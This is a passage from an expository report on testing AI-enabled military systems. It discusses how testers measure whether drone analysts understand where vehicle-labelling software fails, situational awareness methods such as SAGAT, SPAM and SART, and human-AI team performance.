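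A test with few failures gives an imprecise estimate of d′. With only 10 failures, a measured d′ of 1.1 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 2.0, so this test could not reliably rank two analysts. Testers can include far more failures than would occur on a mission, because d′, unlike percentage correct, does not depend directly on the mix of scenes. However, analysts who notice how many failures there are may start to expect them everywhere.

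Yes-or-no questions work well when there is a sharp boundary between the conditions where the software works and those where it fails. If the software is right 60% of the time over snow, an analyst who wrongly predicts that it will work on a particular snowy scene may understand it well and just be unlucky. In such cases, testers can ask how often the software is right in each kind of scene and compare the answers with the measured rates. They should also ask about conditions that nobody has tried, such as smoke, where the right answer is that nobody knows. An analyst who confidently answers 80% for smoke should lose marks, even if later tests confirm the figure.

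Asking analysts to predict the software's errors can reveal understanding that testers would miss if they measured only whether analysts make better decisions with it. An earlier study taught people the kinds of question on which a language model tended to fail, but their answers with the model's help became no more accurate, which made the teaching seem useless. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out that a person may correctly distrust the model's answer but be unable to work out the right one. When they measured whether people could anticipate the model's errors, the teaching did have a positive effect. Likewise, an analyst may know that a label is unreliable and still be unable to identify the vehicle under the snow. That analyst needs another source of information, such as a second drone, rather than more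 teaching about the software's limits.

### Why testers struggle to find the boundary

All of these scores assume that testers know where the system fails. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Pentagon's developmental test office, explains that comprehensive testing of a complex system is feasible only if engineers can describe its performance envelope, so that they can test some points and work out what happens between them. Machine learning has no underlying theory that would let them do this.

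The most obvious obstacle is the number of possible situations. The vehicle software's accuracy might depend on the weather, the time of day, the background, the vehicle's type, distance, speed and camouflage, the camera angle, the state of the lens and the quality of the video link. If each of these ten factors has only three levels, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Testing each combination once, at ten minutes per test, would take more than 13 months around the clock, and a single test would give little information about how often the software fails under that combination.

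Testers normally test only a small set of combinations. Fewer than 20 scenes can include every pairing of any two levels, such as snow with a dirty lens. This works well if failures depend on one or two factors. But a failure that requires three particular levels at once, such as snow, low sun and a vehicle under a tarpaulin, occurs in only one combination in 27, and a set that small may easily miss it.

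Estimating a system's performance between tested points is risky when performance can change suddenly. An aircraft's behaviour changes sharply near the speed of sound, but engineers can predict this from physics. The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 says that for most machine learning, no theory can predict where such changes will occur. Failures can even occur in scattered patches throughout the operating envelope, rather than at its edge. Standard experimental designs assume smooth changes between tested points, so they tend to make a system look more predictable than it is.

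Scattered failures are a problem for operators as well as testers. The guidebook notes that such regions are hard to describe concisely. Even a perfect map of them might be impossible to teach, because workers had so much trouble with a boundary that involved just two combinations of shape, size and colour.

Testers may also vary the wrong things. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the Pentagon, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to find the edge of the road. On many roads, the ground rises at the side because of a kerb or a bank. If the car has learned to look for that rise, it will pass every test on such roads, but on a road beside a cliff, where there is no rise, it will drive over the edge. Testers who varied only the weather, the traffic and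 the road surface would not discover this.

Access to the model's inner workings might reveal what it relies on, but testers often don't have that access. Porter and colleagues report that the programmes they had dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions, and refused to let them attach instruments, to protect proprietary algorithms. Testers can thus be unable to examine a system that its developers understand quite well. Porter and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon obtain rights to decision software and the data it produces, but acknowledge that this goes against companies' interests and that the Pentagon has a history of failing to get such rights. The case for access is still strong because, although neural networks would remain hard to interpret, testers could examine the parts of a system that are easier to understand.

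Rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. If the vehicle software processes 3,000 scenes typical of its missions without a particular kind of failure, testers can be about 95% confident that the failure occurs less than once in every 1,000 scenes. A unit that labels 2,000 vehicles a day could still encounter it daily. The calculation also holds only if the test scenes resemble the mission, and an enemy will try to create conditions that differ from those tested.

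### Mapping the boundary by experiment

Testers can improve on a fixed list of scenes. The February 2025 guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A conventional experiment can estimate the average. To find the worst cases, testers use a search like the one in the guidebook on autonomous systems, where each result determines the next trial. They can also concentrate on conditions that were scarce in the training data. For some models, mathematical methods can establish an upper limit on the size of an error.

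Porter and colleagues suggest looking for surprises as well as failures. Testers write down what they expect the system to do, then investigate every result that differs, including good ones. If the software correctly labels a snow-covered truck that testers expected it to get wrong, they have misjudged where the system fails, and they may also have misjudged it in situations where a mistake is more dangerous. Porter and colleagues add that a force can plan around bad behaviour if it is predictable.

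These methods find failures more efficiently, but they need either many live trials or a good simulator. To check that a simulator is good enough, testers must know which features of the real world affect the system, and that is often what they are trying to discover. A search that finds 50 failures may also have missed others. The resulting map is still much better than nothing for scoring operators, as long as testers mark the blank areas as unknown rather than safe.

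### Model cards and briefing notes

Developers already know some of a system's weaknesses and can list them in a model card, which testers can use to plan their tests. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short statements of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. For the drone unit, a statement might be "Labels are wrong about 40% of the time over snow."

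An analyst can remember only a few such lines, so someone has to choose them. Stringham and colleagues offer two measures for this:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors,

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct answers that fit it.

In the 40-scene test, vehicles partly hidden by trees accounted for 6 of the 10 errors, a coverage of 60%. The software was also right about 6 such vehicles, which gives an error ratio of 1. A warning about trees is worth including on the card. A warning about "difficult scenes" would be too vague to use, even if it covered every error, and one about a single model of tractor might be accurate but cover almost none of them.

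The researchers applied these measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, looking for types of problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five such types for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which accounted for 38% of its errors, and one for the stronger GPT-4o, which accounted for 11%. A GPT-4o user would have had less to learn, but even after learning it perfectly would have had no warning of nearly nine in ten errors. If military models show the same pattern, better ones will have shorter cards that cover a smaller share of their failures.

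The researchers already knew the type of each problem, but military testers usually have to discover the failure patterns themselves. The same study tested automatic methods for doing this. Asking a language model to describe what the failures had in common came close to recovering the known patterns, but the grouping method from the earlier, unsuccessful teaching study did not.

Cards also go out of date with each update, and writing one doesn't mean anyone will read it. Testers had documented before 2003 that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the crews still went to war without being taught this. A card is best used as a source of test questions, since testers can check whether analysts know what is on it.

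### Systems that report their own uncertainty

Alternatively, the software could show how likely each label is to be correct. An analyst would then see "truck, 55%" instead of "truck" and could check the doubtful labels without having to remember how snow or trees affect the software's accuracy. The percentages are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 55% of the labels marked 55% are correct.

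Software's confidence percentages can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, because developers adjust them using data they already have. The software might label a combine harvester "rocket launcher, 97%" only because the harvester looks less like the other eleven types. Bansal and colleagues also cite research showing that people have difficulty interpreting probabilities. Calibration makes the analyst's task easier in familiar conditions, but the analyst still has to know where the percentages stop being reliable.

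Testers can measure whether such a display helps by giving one group of analysts the scenes with the percentages and another the same scenes without them, then comparing the groups' sensitivity (d′). If d′ rises in ordinary scenes but falls for harvesters and smoke, the display has made analysts more dependent on the software where it is weakest.

### Limits on permitted use

A force can also restrict a system to conditions in which testers have found it reliable. It might forbid analysts to act on the system's labels when there is snow, or have the software hide labels when the temperature is below freezing. Operators then need to know only one rule, rather than all the conditions in which the system is unreliable.

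Porter and colleagues propose a version of this for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too complicated to simulate. They compare it to the training of hospital doctors, who begin with low-risk work under supervision. The system first performs only its least risky function in service. Meanwhile, it records what it would have done in riskier functions, and testers use the records to decide whether to allow more functions. The vehicle software might start by sorting old video for archivists while it also labels live video, with the labels hidden from analysts. Testers would gradually collect rare scenes that no test range could supply, and could use them to question analysts before the live labels appeared on their screens.

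Of the four remedies, this is probably the safest for a new system, because it doesn't depend on operators recognising each failure. But a limit strict enough to exclude most failures may also exclude the missions the force bought the system for, and commanders will be tempted to relax it in wartime. Testers can write limits only for conditions they know about. A ban on using the labels in snow also works only if the analyst notices when it starts to snow.

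## Testing situational awareness, from fighter simulators to AI advisers

To find out whether an analyst noticed the first snow on a road, testers have to ask close to the moment it appeared. By the end of the mission, the analyst may have forgotten, or may have worked out from later events what must have happened. The most thoroughly studied method is to stop the mission and ask on the spot. Most methods that leave the mission running are less accurate.

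### Freezing the simulator

Mica Endsley devised the stopping method to compare cockpit designs. In a 1988 paper, Endsley presented it as an objective measure of a pilot's situational awareness with a given aircraft design, and named it the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A pilot flies a simulated mission. Testers freeze the simulation at a moment the pilot cannot predict and blank the displays. The pilot answers factual questions, called probes, such as where the enemy aircraft are, and then the mission resumes. Testers score the answers against ground truth, the independently recorded facts at the moment of the freeze. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports that in an early comparison of old and new aircraft electronics, the technique showed that pilots were better at finding enemy aircraft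 with the new targeting system.

Endsley gives rules for the procedure in a chapter of a conference volume, Garland and Endsley (1995), *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. Testers freeze the simulator at random moments, because pilots soon notice if freezes follow particular events and begin to prepare for them. Testers should avoid freezes in the first three to five minutes, while pilots are still forming a picture of the fight, and leave at least a minute between freezes. Each freeze lasts a fixed time, such as two minutes, even if questions remain. Pilots who are unsure should guess, as they would in flight, and a blank answer counts as wrong. An answer is right if it falls within a set tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour either side of the true speed. When the same people try each design, 30 to 60 answers to each question per design have usually been enough.

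### From goals to questions

Before testers can write the questions, they need to know what the operator should be aware of. They usually find out through goal-directed task analysis. They interview people who know the job, list the operator's goals and break each goal down into the decisions it requires. For each decision, they list the facts the operator has to perceive, what the operator has to understand from those facts together, and what the operator has to foresee. These are the three levels in Endsley's definition of situational awareness, and each item on the list can become a question. Green and colleagues describe the analysis as slow but crucial.

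Suppose that one goal of the drone unit is to protect a convoy from rocket launchers. One of the decisions is whether to report a vehicle labelled "rocket launcher" at once or check the video first. The analysis might yield these questions:

| Level | Question during the freeze | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | "Which of the six feeds have frozen?" | Video log |
| Perception | "On which roads is it snowing?" | Simulator record |
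| Comprehension | "Which launcher labels need checking before you report them?" | Expert who knows the software's test results |
| Comprehension | "Which vehicles could hit the convoy now?" | Simulated positions and weapon ranges |
| Projection | "Which road will the snow reach next?" | Scripted weather |
| Projection | "Which vehicles will have the convoy in range in five minutes?" | Scripted routes |

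A simulator can supply most of the facts about feeds and positions, but it may have no record of which labels operators should doubt. For such questions, Endsley recommends that an experienced observer who can see everything in the simulation decide the right answer.

Even testers who are interested only in frozen feeds should ask analysts about other parts of the situation. Suppose they compare the unit's present screen with a new one that shows a large clock on every feed, and pause the simulator 40 times with each. Analysts correctly name the frozen feeds in 18 pauses with the old screen (45%) and 34 with the new one (85%). But they correctly name the vehicles in range of the convoy in 32 pauses with the old screen (80%) and only 24 with the new one (60%), perhaps because the clocks distract them from the road. Testers who asked only about feeds would recommend the new screen. Testers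 who averaged the two scores might also recommend it, since the average rises from 62.5% to 72.5%.

Endsley warns that an apparent improvement in one area may be such a shift of attention. Testers can address this by drawing the questions for each freeze at random from the full set, so that analysts can't prepare for particular topics, and by reporting the results for each question separately.

Another chapter of Garland and Endsley's volume, by Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø, describes how they adapted the technique for nuclear power stations. Their questions cover 35 readings, such as the water level in a pressure vessel, and ask how each has changed, how it compares with normal and how it is likely to change. The researchers count hits and false alarms, as in the signal detection scores for boundary awareness. In one trial, the scores of six staff members largely matched the researchers'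 predicted order of competence. The drone unit could use the same scoring for frozen feeds.

### Questions while the task runs

Blanking the screens takes away information that operators normally look up. An analyst may not have memorised the weather on all six roads but may know where to find it. The psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues therefore developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) in the mid-1990s. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts the question when there is time, and answers with the displays still visible. Since the operator can look up the answer, testers score how long a correct answer takes. An analyst who already knows that the third feed has frozen will answer faster than one who has to search the displays.

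SPAM needs the same preparation as SAGAT. For *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers*, a 2025 air traffic control study, researchers divided the handling of a departing aircraft into steps and marked each as perceiving, understanding or predicting before they wrote any questions. Testers can also disguise the questions as part of an exercise. For example, a colleague playing the convoy commander could radio the analyst to ask whether the northern road is clear.

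Endsley compared the two methods in a 2021 meta-analysis. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a January 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, summarises the results. The main score was sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference researchers had expected, for instance between two displays. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5% across 152 studies, while SPAM's was 64%. In the 64 studies that had followed the SAGAT procedure properly, its sensitivity was 94%. Poor practice included freezing the simulation only once or twice and adding all the answers together.

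SPAM was also more disruptive than SAGAT, although it leaves the task running. It harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, whereas none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found such an effect. This is probably because SPAM questions compete with the work for the operator's attention, while SAGAT pauses the work. However, a study of construction workers found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT. Operators can also put off a SPAM question until they are less busy, so SPAM may not measure the busiest moments.

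These percentages probably overstate how well both methods work, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds the expected difference. Endsley also invented one of the two methods. Publication bias should affect both, however, so the gap between the percentages is more informative than either one alone. The 2026 review recommends SAGAT as the best current practice.

### Self-ratings

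The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Richard Taylor developed for the design of aircrew systems, is much cheaper. After a mission, operators rate how well they understood the situation (U), how much it demanded of their attention (D) and how much attention they had to give it (S, for supply). The score is

SA = U − (D − S).

The formula subtracts any excess of demand (D) over supply (S) from the operator's understanding (U). Suppose two analysts rate each on a scale from 1 to 7. The first missed both a frozen feed and the snow, had a quiet shift, and answers U = 6, D = 2 and S = 5, which gives a score of 6 − (2 − 5) = 9. The second noticed both, spent the shift checking labels, and answers U = 5, D = 6 and S = 5, which gives 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. The less aware analyst scores more than twice as high, partly because of misplaced confidence and partly because the formula subtracts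 points for demanding situations. Many researchers therefore object that SART largely measures workload.

Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis compared self-ratings of situational awareness with scores from two objective measures, SAGAT and SPAM. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that a few studies in the meta-analysis found moderate correlations between SART, a self-rating scale, and the objective scores, but most found no significant correlation. Similar scales for aircrew and infantry had mixed results. SART ratings did correlate with a standard workload questionnaire, and self-ratings in general correlated with confidence. Self-ratings can also depend on how the mission ended, since people who succeed tend to conclude that they knew what was going on.

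In one study, participants judged whether statements about the situation were true and said how sure they were of each answer. Those with higher SART ratings were more confident but less accurate. SART therefore measures perceived situational awareness, meaning how aware operators say they are. Perceived awareness matters because an analyst who is wrong but confident will not ask for help. To identify such an analyst, testers also need an objective score.

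Confidence seems to be more informative when people rate each answer separately. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of people searching for undersea threats, measured how well their confidence in each judgement tracked its accuracy. The scale runs from 0.5, for no relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. Before the experiment's fatigue phase, average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 and were about the same whether or not software pointed out possible targets. Testers who already use probes could collect confidence ratings with little extra effort.

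### Observers, behaviour and eye movements

Another option is to have an expert watch and rate the operator. The Situation Awareness Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale, which military psychologists wrote for platoon leaders in urban combat exercises, lists behaviors an observer can see. Its scores correlated with SAGAT scores in a study of 14 infantry participants. To use the scale for drone analysts, a test team would have to rewrite it, starting with a new task analysis, and could not assume that the new version worked as well. Observers' ratings of medical teams also tend to be less reliable for situational awareness than for other skills. An observer can hear an analyst report snow, but cannot tell whether a silent analyst missed the snow or saw it and judged it unimportant.

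Testers can also plant an event and time the response. They might freeze one feed and use the system's log to measure how long the analyst takes to send another drone, without interrupting the mission. A fast response is good evidence that the analyst noticed, but a slow one is ambiguous because the analyst may have noticed at once and had something more urgent to do. Green and colleagues add that few ready-made measures of this kind exist, so each test team has to validate its own or risk measuring something other than situational awareness.

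Eye tracking shows where the analyst looked, which helps in measuring perception but is little help in measuring comprehension. Someone can stare at a launcher label for five seconds without thinking of the snow around the vehicle. Of the studies covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness*, ten compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, and four of those found a significant correlation for at least one eye-movement measure. Eye movements also change with workload and stress. For a military test, the equipment is expensive, the analysis needs specialists, and the data may count as protected health information. The main advantage of eye tracking is that it records continuously, so testers can check whether the analyst looked at the feed in the minute before a mistake.

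### How well the scores predict performance

A measure of awareness is of little use if people who score well do no better at their work. Bakdash and colleagues (2022) combined 678 results from 77 papers to test whether awareness was linked to performance. The average correlation was about medium at most for each of the ten measures they examined. By the usual convention, a medium correlation is about 0.3, which would mean that awareness scores accounted for about 9% of the differences in performance.

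In Green and colleagues' summary, SART predicted mission performance only weakly, and the infantry self-rating scale did not predict it. SAGAT and SPAM predicted it about equally well, and the observer scale for platoon leaders was also somewhat predictive. Endsley (2021) rates SAGAT's ability to predict performance as high, which is more favourable than the pooled figures suggest. In sport, SAGAT scores did not significantly predict results, perhaps because strength and speed matter so much.

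A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 results from 87 studies and again found a moderate positive link between situation awareness and performance. Of the seven factors it related to awareness, the type of task had the strongest association. A force should therefore be wary of assuming that analysts who score well when watching a country road will do as well when watching a city.

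We would expect a modest correlation if awareness is one of several causes of success. An analyst who knows exactly what is happening can still fail because there is no second drone to send, and an unaware analyst can succeed by luck. If awareness scores predicted performance perfectly, testers could skip the probes and judge operators by mission results alone. But because the correlation is modest, a programme office cannot present a better awareness score as proof that missions will go better.

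### Why operational tests still use surveys

Despite this evidence, testers in American operational tests measure situational awareness mostly with surveys. Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses give two main reasons. Testers don't agree on what situational awareness is, so some test plans settle for a general question about it. Operational tests are also supposed to resemble combat, and pausing them to ask questions makes them less realistic. A questionnaire at the end doesn't interrupt the mission and needs almost no preparation. But after a long mission, operators are tired, their memories are unreliable, and they may have several other forms to fill in.

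The researchers accept a good survey for a system that might affect situational awareness but has some other purpose. For systems meant to improve it, such as command posts and surveillance equipment, they want objective measures and a comparison with whatever the force used before. The vehicle software would be in this second group. To allow probe questions while keeping the main test realistic, they suggest running a small extra test alongside it. This could use a simulator, or a field exercise of less than a day in which some crews follow a more tightly controlled scenario with pauses for questions. This seems a sensible compromise, although it takes money and preparation time, which CDAO's framework allows programmes to say they lack.

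They also propose using reports that soldiers already make. Commanders list their "essential elements of information", the facts they most need about the enemy and the surroundings, and soldiers report what they find. Test organisers who know the true answers could score these reports for completeness, accuracy and speed without asking any extra questions. If a commander's list has 50 vehicles and an analyst reports 40 of them, identifying 34 correctly, the analyst has covered 80% of the list and 85% of the reports are right. Testers would also time each report from when the image opened.

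The researchers stress that nobody has yet validated this method. Its main advantage is realism, since reporting is part of the job. It is harder to apply to free-running mock battles, where organisers may not know who was where. AI-enabled systems add a further difficulty. In clear weather, an analyst who forwards every vehicle label from the software without looking at the video will send in excellent reports, so the score would measure the software's accuracy rather than the analyst's awareness. Testers could reduce this problem by separately scoring reports on vehicles that the software mislabelled, and by including items that the software does not supply, such as whether a vehicle's crew has dismounted.

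### Memory and disturbance

Critics often object that SAGAT tests memory. With the screens blank, an analyst who understood the situation may be unable to recall which of six feeds was which. Endsley replies that people can remember information for a while when they are working with it. In an earlier experiment, pilots reporting on the situation five or six minutes into a freeze showed no signs of forgetting it. The 2021 meta-analysis also found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time.

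*The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a 2022 study, complicates that reply. Participants practised a demanding memory task for two weeks, and their SAGAT scores in a flight simulator then rose significantly. Better memory may have helped them answer the questions, or it may have helped them follow the flight, in which case their awareness did improve. Their SART ratings also rose, and SART doesn't involve recalling facts with the screens blank, so the second explanation is at least plausible. A test team worried about memory can ask some of the questions again with the screens on. If an analyst then finds the frozen feed in one second, they probably already knew where to look.

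Other critics object that freezes change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who averaged about 2,800 flying hours. Each flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled enemy aircraft. In five missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In the other ten, they were told that one might come, and it came in five of them. The pilots shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions. They were themselves shot down slightly more often when they had been warned of a freeze that never came, but the difference was not statistically significant.

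The experiment, described in Garland and Endsley, is good evidence against a large effect. It can't exclude a small one, because it had only six pilots and the analysis treated their 90 missions as independent. Researchers reviewing SAGAT still disagree on whether it is intrusive, partly because they mean different things by the word. Some ask whether freezes harm performance, and the evidence suggests that they usually don't. Others mean that nobody can freeze a real operation, which is true.

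### Is the concept circular?

Some critics reject the concept itself. The psychologist John Flach, in another chapter of Garland and Endsley's volume, warns that a description of a phenomenon can come to be treated as an explanation of it. In the Patriot case, one could say that the officer at the command post ordered the launchers to ready because the officer had lost situational awareness, and then cite the order as evidence of that loss. Flach compares this with the old theory that heat was a substance called caloric. Scientists could measure heat, but calling it a substance did not explain why a kettle boils.

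Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a related argument in 2004, calling situational awareness a "folk model", an everyday idea that sounds scientific. In their view, it replaces one label with another instead of breaking an event down into specific processes that researchers could study, and it is so flexible that no evidence could disprove it. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments distinguishes situational awareness from attention, memory, workload and performance.

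The criticism is strongest against accident reports that infer a lack of awareness from the accident, and much weaker against probes, because testers score the answers without reference to how the mission ends. If a pilot answers every question correctly and is then shot down, the claim that poor awareness caused the loss is false. In that sense, SAGAT makes the concept open to disproof. A single overall score may still mean little. Charles Billings, who wrote the volume's opening commentary, agrees with Flach that nobody can measure an abstraction, but thinks researchers can measure what an operator knows about each relevant part of a situation. Engineers can act on a specific finding such as "analysts missed 55% of frozen feeds", but not on an overall score such as "situational awareness was 62%".

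Billings also draws on Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness is perfect knowledge of the situation, attainable awareness is the most that anyone could know from the information available, and actual awareness is what the operator knows. If a feed freezes and analysts miss the stopped clock in its corner, their actual awareness falls short of attainable awareness, and better training or a more obvious display may help. If nothing on the screen shows that the feed has frozen, no analyst could do better, and the designers have to add the missing information. Before blaming operators for a low score, testers should check whether the screen showed the information needed to answer correctly.

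Flach also advises researchers to combine several methods with different weaknesses, because every method, including behavioural ones, affects what it measures. He observes that people in artificial laboratory tasks are easily swayed by what the experimenter expects, while experts doing their own job are hard to influence even when researchers try. This is a good reason to test real analysts on realistic missions, even though students are easier to recruit.

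### When automation takes over the work

Most of these methods date from a time when operators did the work themselves. An operator who supervises an AI may have less reason to follow the situation. Green and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which Endsley used probes to compare levels of automation. Operators' comprehension of the situation was worse under full automation than under partial automation or none. People who gather and combine information to make a decision learn what is going on in the process, but if a machine makes the decision, they have to make a separate effort to understand.

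Automation can also help by reducing how much an operator has to do. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that situational awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. A force that automates the labelling of vehicles and then doubles the number of feeds per analyst may reduce situational awareness, because the analyst is less involved in each decision and just as busy as before. Testers should use the level of automation and number of feeds that the force intends to use in service, because results from an easier setup may not apply there.

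### An adviser that is right 60% of the time

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) examined what happens when operators see the information behind an AI adviser's recommendations. They asked people to imagine that they commanded a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to decide whether to land a probe. Participants studied six charts of the planned descent, showing factors such as speed and heating, and chose to go ahead or abort. They then saw the recommendation of an "AI Mission Computer", which assessed the same landing, and made a final decision.

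The researchers varied how much participants knew about the conditions around the landing. One group saw only the charts. A second also saw the positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A third saw the same information as the second and had to answer a simple question about each item, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Half of each group also had to mark every chart as good, bad or doubtful.

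The experiment had two phases, each with a different group of 90 online participants. In the first phase, the computer was always right. In the second, it was right in 60% of landings and failed in particular weather, but nobody told the participants this. Because the groups were different, no participant saw a reliable adviser become unreliable. Everyone did six practice rounds, and those who met a set standard went on to ten scored ones.

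With the accurate computer, the extra context improved people's first judgements. Before seeing the computer's advice, participants without the context agreed with it 60% to 85% of the time, and those with the context agreed 80% to 95% of the time. After they saw the advice, agreement rose to about 90% in every group. A test that measured only final decisions with a reliable adviser would have shown no benefit from the context.

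Context helped when the adviser was wrong and participants should ideally have rejected every recommendation. Participants without context often accepted the wrong recommendations, while agreement fell towards 40% among those with the most context. The effect of context was statistically significant for these decisions (p = 0.0006) but not for final decisions overall (p = 0.08), because six in ten recommendations were right and worth accepting. Marking the charts made no significant difference. Context did not significantly change how much participants said they trusted the computer, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement. Participants with context also reported more effort and mental demand.

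Srivastava and colleagues conclude that context improved situational awareness and helped people understand the AI's limits. The first conclusion is plausible, but they acknowledge that they could not measure the awareness of participants who saw no context. The second is less certain because the weather screen, which contained the clue to when the computer would fail, also helped participants judge for themselves whether a landing was safe. Someone who saw a dust storm over the landing site could reject the advice without learning anything about the computer. Asking participants afterwards in what weather the computer tended to fail would have helped to show whether they had learned its limits. The researchers also designed every error so that a novice could detect it, but real systems may make errors that a novice cannot detect.

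The researchers used agreement between person and computer as a rough indicator of shared situational awareness. The most useful lesson for a military test may be that this measure works only while the computer is right. When the computer is wrong, a person who agrees with it is also wrong, just as the two Patriot batteries whose reports matched on 2 April 2003 were both mistaken.

Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that people cannot share situational awareness with autonomous systems. They think such systems have too few possible responses for a complex environment, cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise, and have no equivalent of the pain and pleasure that guide people. The paper contains no experiment. The claim about reasoning is hard to defend for the best language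 models of 2026, though it fits software that picks one of twelve labels. If testers score the operator's answers and the AI's output separately against ground truth, they do not need to settle whether the two can share awareness.

### Questions about the AI's own state

Testers who want to know whether operators have noticed that an AI is failing need to ask about the AI, because scores on a general awareness measure may not change when the AI gets worse. In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, a 2023 study, people used either a reliable or an unreliable assistant in a vehicle. SAGAT scores on the perception questions averaged 81.25% with both assistants. On the comprehension questions they averaged 59% with the reliable assistant and 57% with the unreliable one, a difference well within chance. Mood had a larger effect, with happy participants answering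 70% of the perception questions correctly, compared with 88% for those in a neutral mood.

For the drone unit, testers could add questions such as "Which vehicles has the software relabelled in the last minute?" and "Which labels come from a feed that is no longer live?", and check the answers against the software's log. They could also ask a projection question, such as "If this truck drives on into the snow, will its label stay the same?" To score the answer, they can run the software on the rest of the scripted scene while the analyst's screens are blank and see whether the label changes.

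These questions work best alongside a written test before the mission, because the two together show what kind of knowledge is missing. A simulator test with two questions would have shown whether the Patriot officer at the command post misunderstood automatic mode or had lost track of whether it was on. Testers could ask before the exercise what happens when a launcher in automatic mode returns to ready status, and ask during a freeze which mode the batteries were in.

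An analyst's answers about snow can be sorted in the same way. A wrong answer in the written test points to a gap in boundary awareness. If the analyst passes that test but fails to report in the freeze that it is snowing, the problem is perception, and a weather alert on the screen might help. Some analysts will pass the written test and report the snow but not name the launcher label as one to check. They know both facts but have not connected them, probably because they were busy. Another lecture on snow would do little, but software that marked doubtful labels, or a second analyst, might help.

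## Judging the human-AI team by results alone

A commander waiting for the drone unit's test report may have little patience for questions about frozen feeds and combine harvesters. The convoy needs analysts who find rocket launchers quickly and rarely make mistakes. The commander could argue that if analysts do this better with the software than without it, their beliefs about how it works don't matter.

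### The case for measuring only results

One strength of this argument is that mission results don't depend on a theory of what operators ought to know. Testers need such a theory to write a knowledge test, and they may ask about snow when the real problem is dust. Mission results reflect everything that affects performance, including workload, the screen, training and causes nobody has thought of. Judging by results also gives credit to operators who misunderstand the system but use it well.

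The Patriot case offers some support. In tests in the 1990s, results alone showed that the system would engage friendly aircraft, and the Army assumed that operators would make up for this. Testers could have checked that assumption without questioning anyone, by running the same simulated flights once in automatic mode and once with a crew in control and counting the friendly aircraft engaged each time.

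Results can also show whether a system needs an operator. An analyst might understand the vehicle software perfectly and still make worse decisions with it than the software makes alone. To find out, testers have to compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley) and the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a tool that could make this comparison. They wanted an "evaluation harness", a common set of software and methods for testing any company's AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the programme is called MYSTIC DEPOT and gave companies about two weeks to respond. The Defense News correspondent Peck quotes the announcement's requirement that tests show "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission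 outcomes than either humans or AI alone".

The harness should also let experts assess workload and usability in all three arrangements, simulate stress and failing networks, and attack the AI with hostile prompts. These harsh conditions would partly address the worry that good results come from easy tests. None of the requirements that DefenseScoop and Peck describe concerns what operators understand.

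### Teams that do worse than the AI

Researchers distinguish two ways in which a team can succeed. If H is the score of people alone, A the score of the AI alone and T the score of the team, then

augmentation = T − H,

synergy = T − (the higher of H and A).

Suppose analysts alone identify 70% of vehicles correctly, the software alone 85%, and analysts with the software 80%. The team does 10 points better than the analysts alone (augmentation) but 5 points worse than the software alone, so synergy is −5. A test that didn't measure the software on its own would make this look like a success, although the force would get more accurate labels from the software alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) points out that most people who praise human-AI teams assume there is synergy, since otherwise they would use either the humans or the AI, whichever is better.

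Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in those the team scored on average 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, with only small checks by people. Still, the same researchers' 2024 review of mostly older kinds of AI had found a similar pattern.

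There are exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help outperformed the better of the two working separately by about 10%. All three arrangements also used a conventional planning program. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, but the study had roughly a one-in-twenty chance of detecting a difference that small. Its participants were not experts, and experts might have added more.

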